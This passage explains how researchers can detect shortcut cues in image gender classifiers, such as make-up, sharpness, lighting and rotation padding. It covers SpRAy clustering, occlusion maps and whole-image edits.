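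Researchers could use SpRAy to look for a make-up shortcut without make-up labels. Many but not all of the women in CelebA have heavy make-up, so if a gender classifier relies on make-up, the maps of women might separate into one group with bright eye corners and another without. The maps of men would be less useful because hardly any of the men have heavy make-up, whereas the horse tag appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures.

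Lighting and image quality are more like the blur. Suppose the portraits of women in a collection have slightly softer focus than those of men. A network could measure sharpness wherever a face has fine detail, such as the lashes, brows and hairline. Covering the lashes would then remove evidence about sharpness, so the occlusion map would be bright at the eyes. A researcher might well conclude from that map that the network had learned to detect mascara.

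Editing the whole picture can help distinguish whether a classifier relies on make-up, sharpness or lighting. If slightly blurring portraits of men without make-up changes many of their labels to "female", sharpness affects the classifier's labels. Brightening every pixel by the same amount tests for lighting. Neither test needs a saliency map, but researchers have to think of a cue before they can test for it.

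Pose could affect a classifier even less obviously, through the corners of the picture. Software that rotates a tilted head upright has to fill the corners left empty, as the padding software filled the strips around the aeroplanes. If women in a collection tilt their heads more often than men, the filled corners would predict gender. A map that covers only the face, like the one that highlighted the corners of the eyes, could not show whether a classifier relied on the filled corners.
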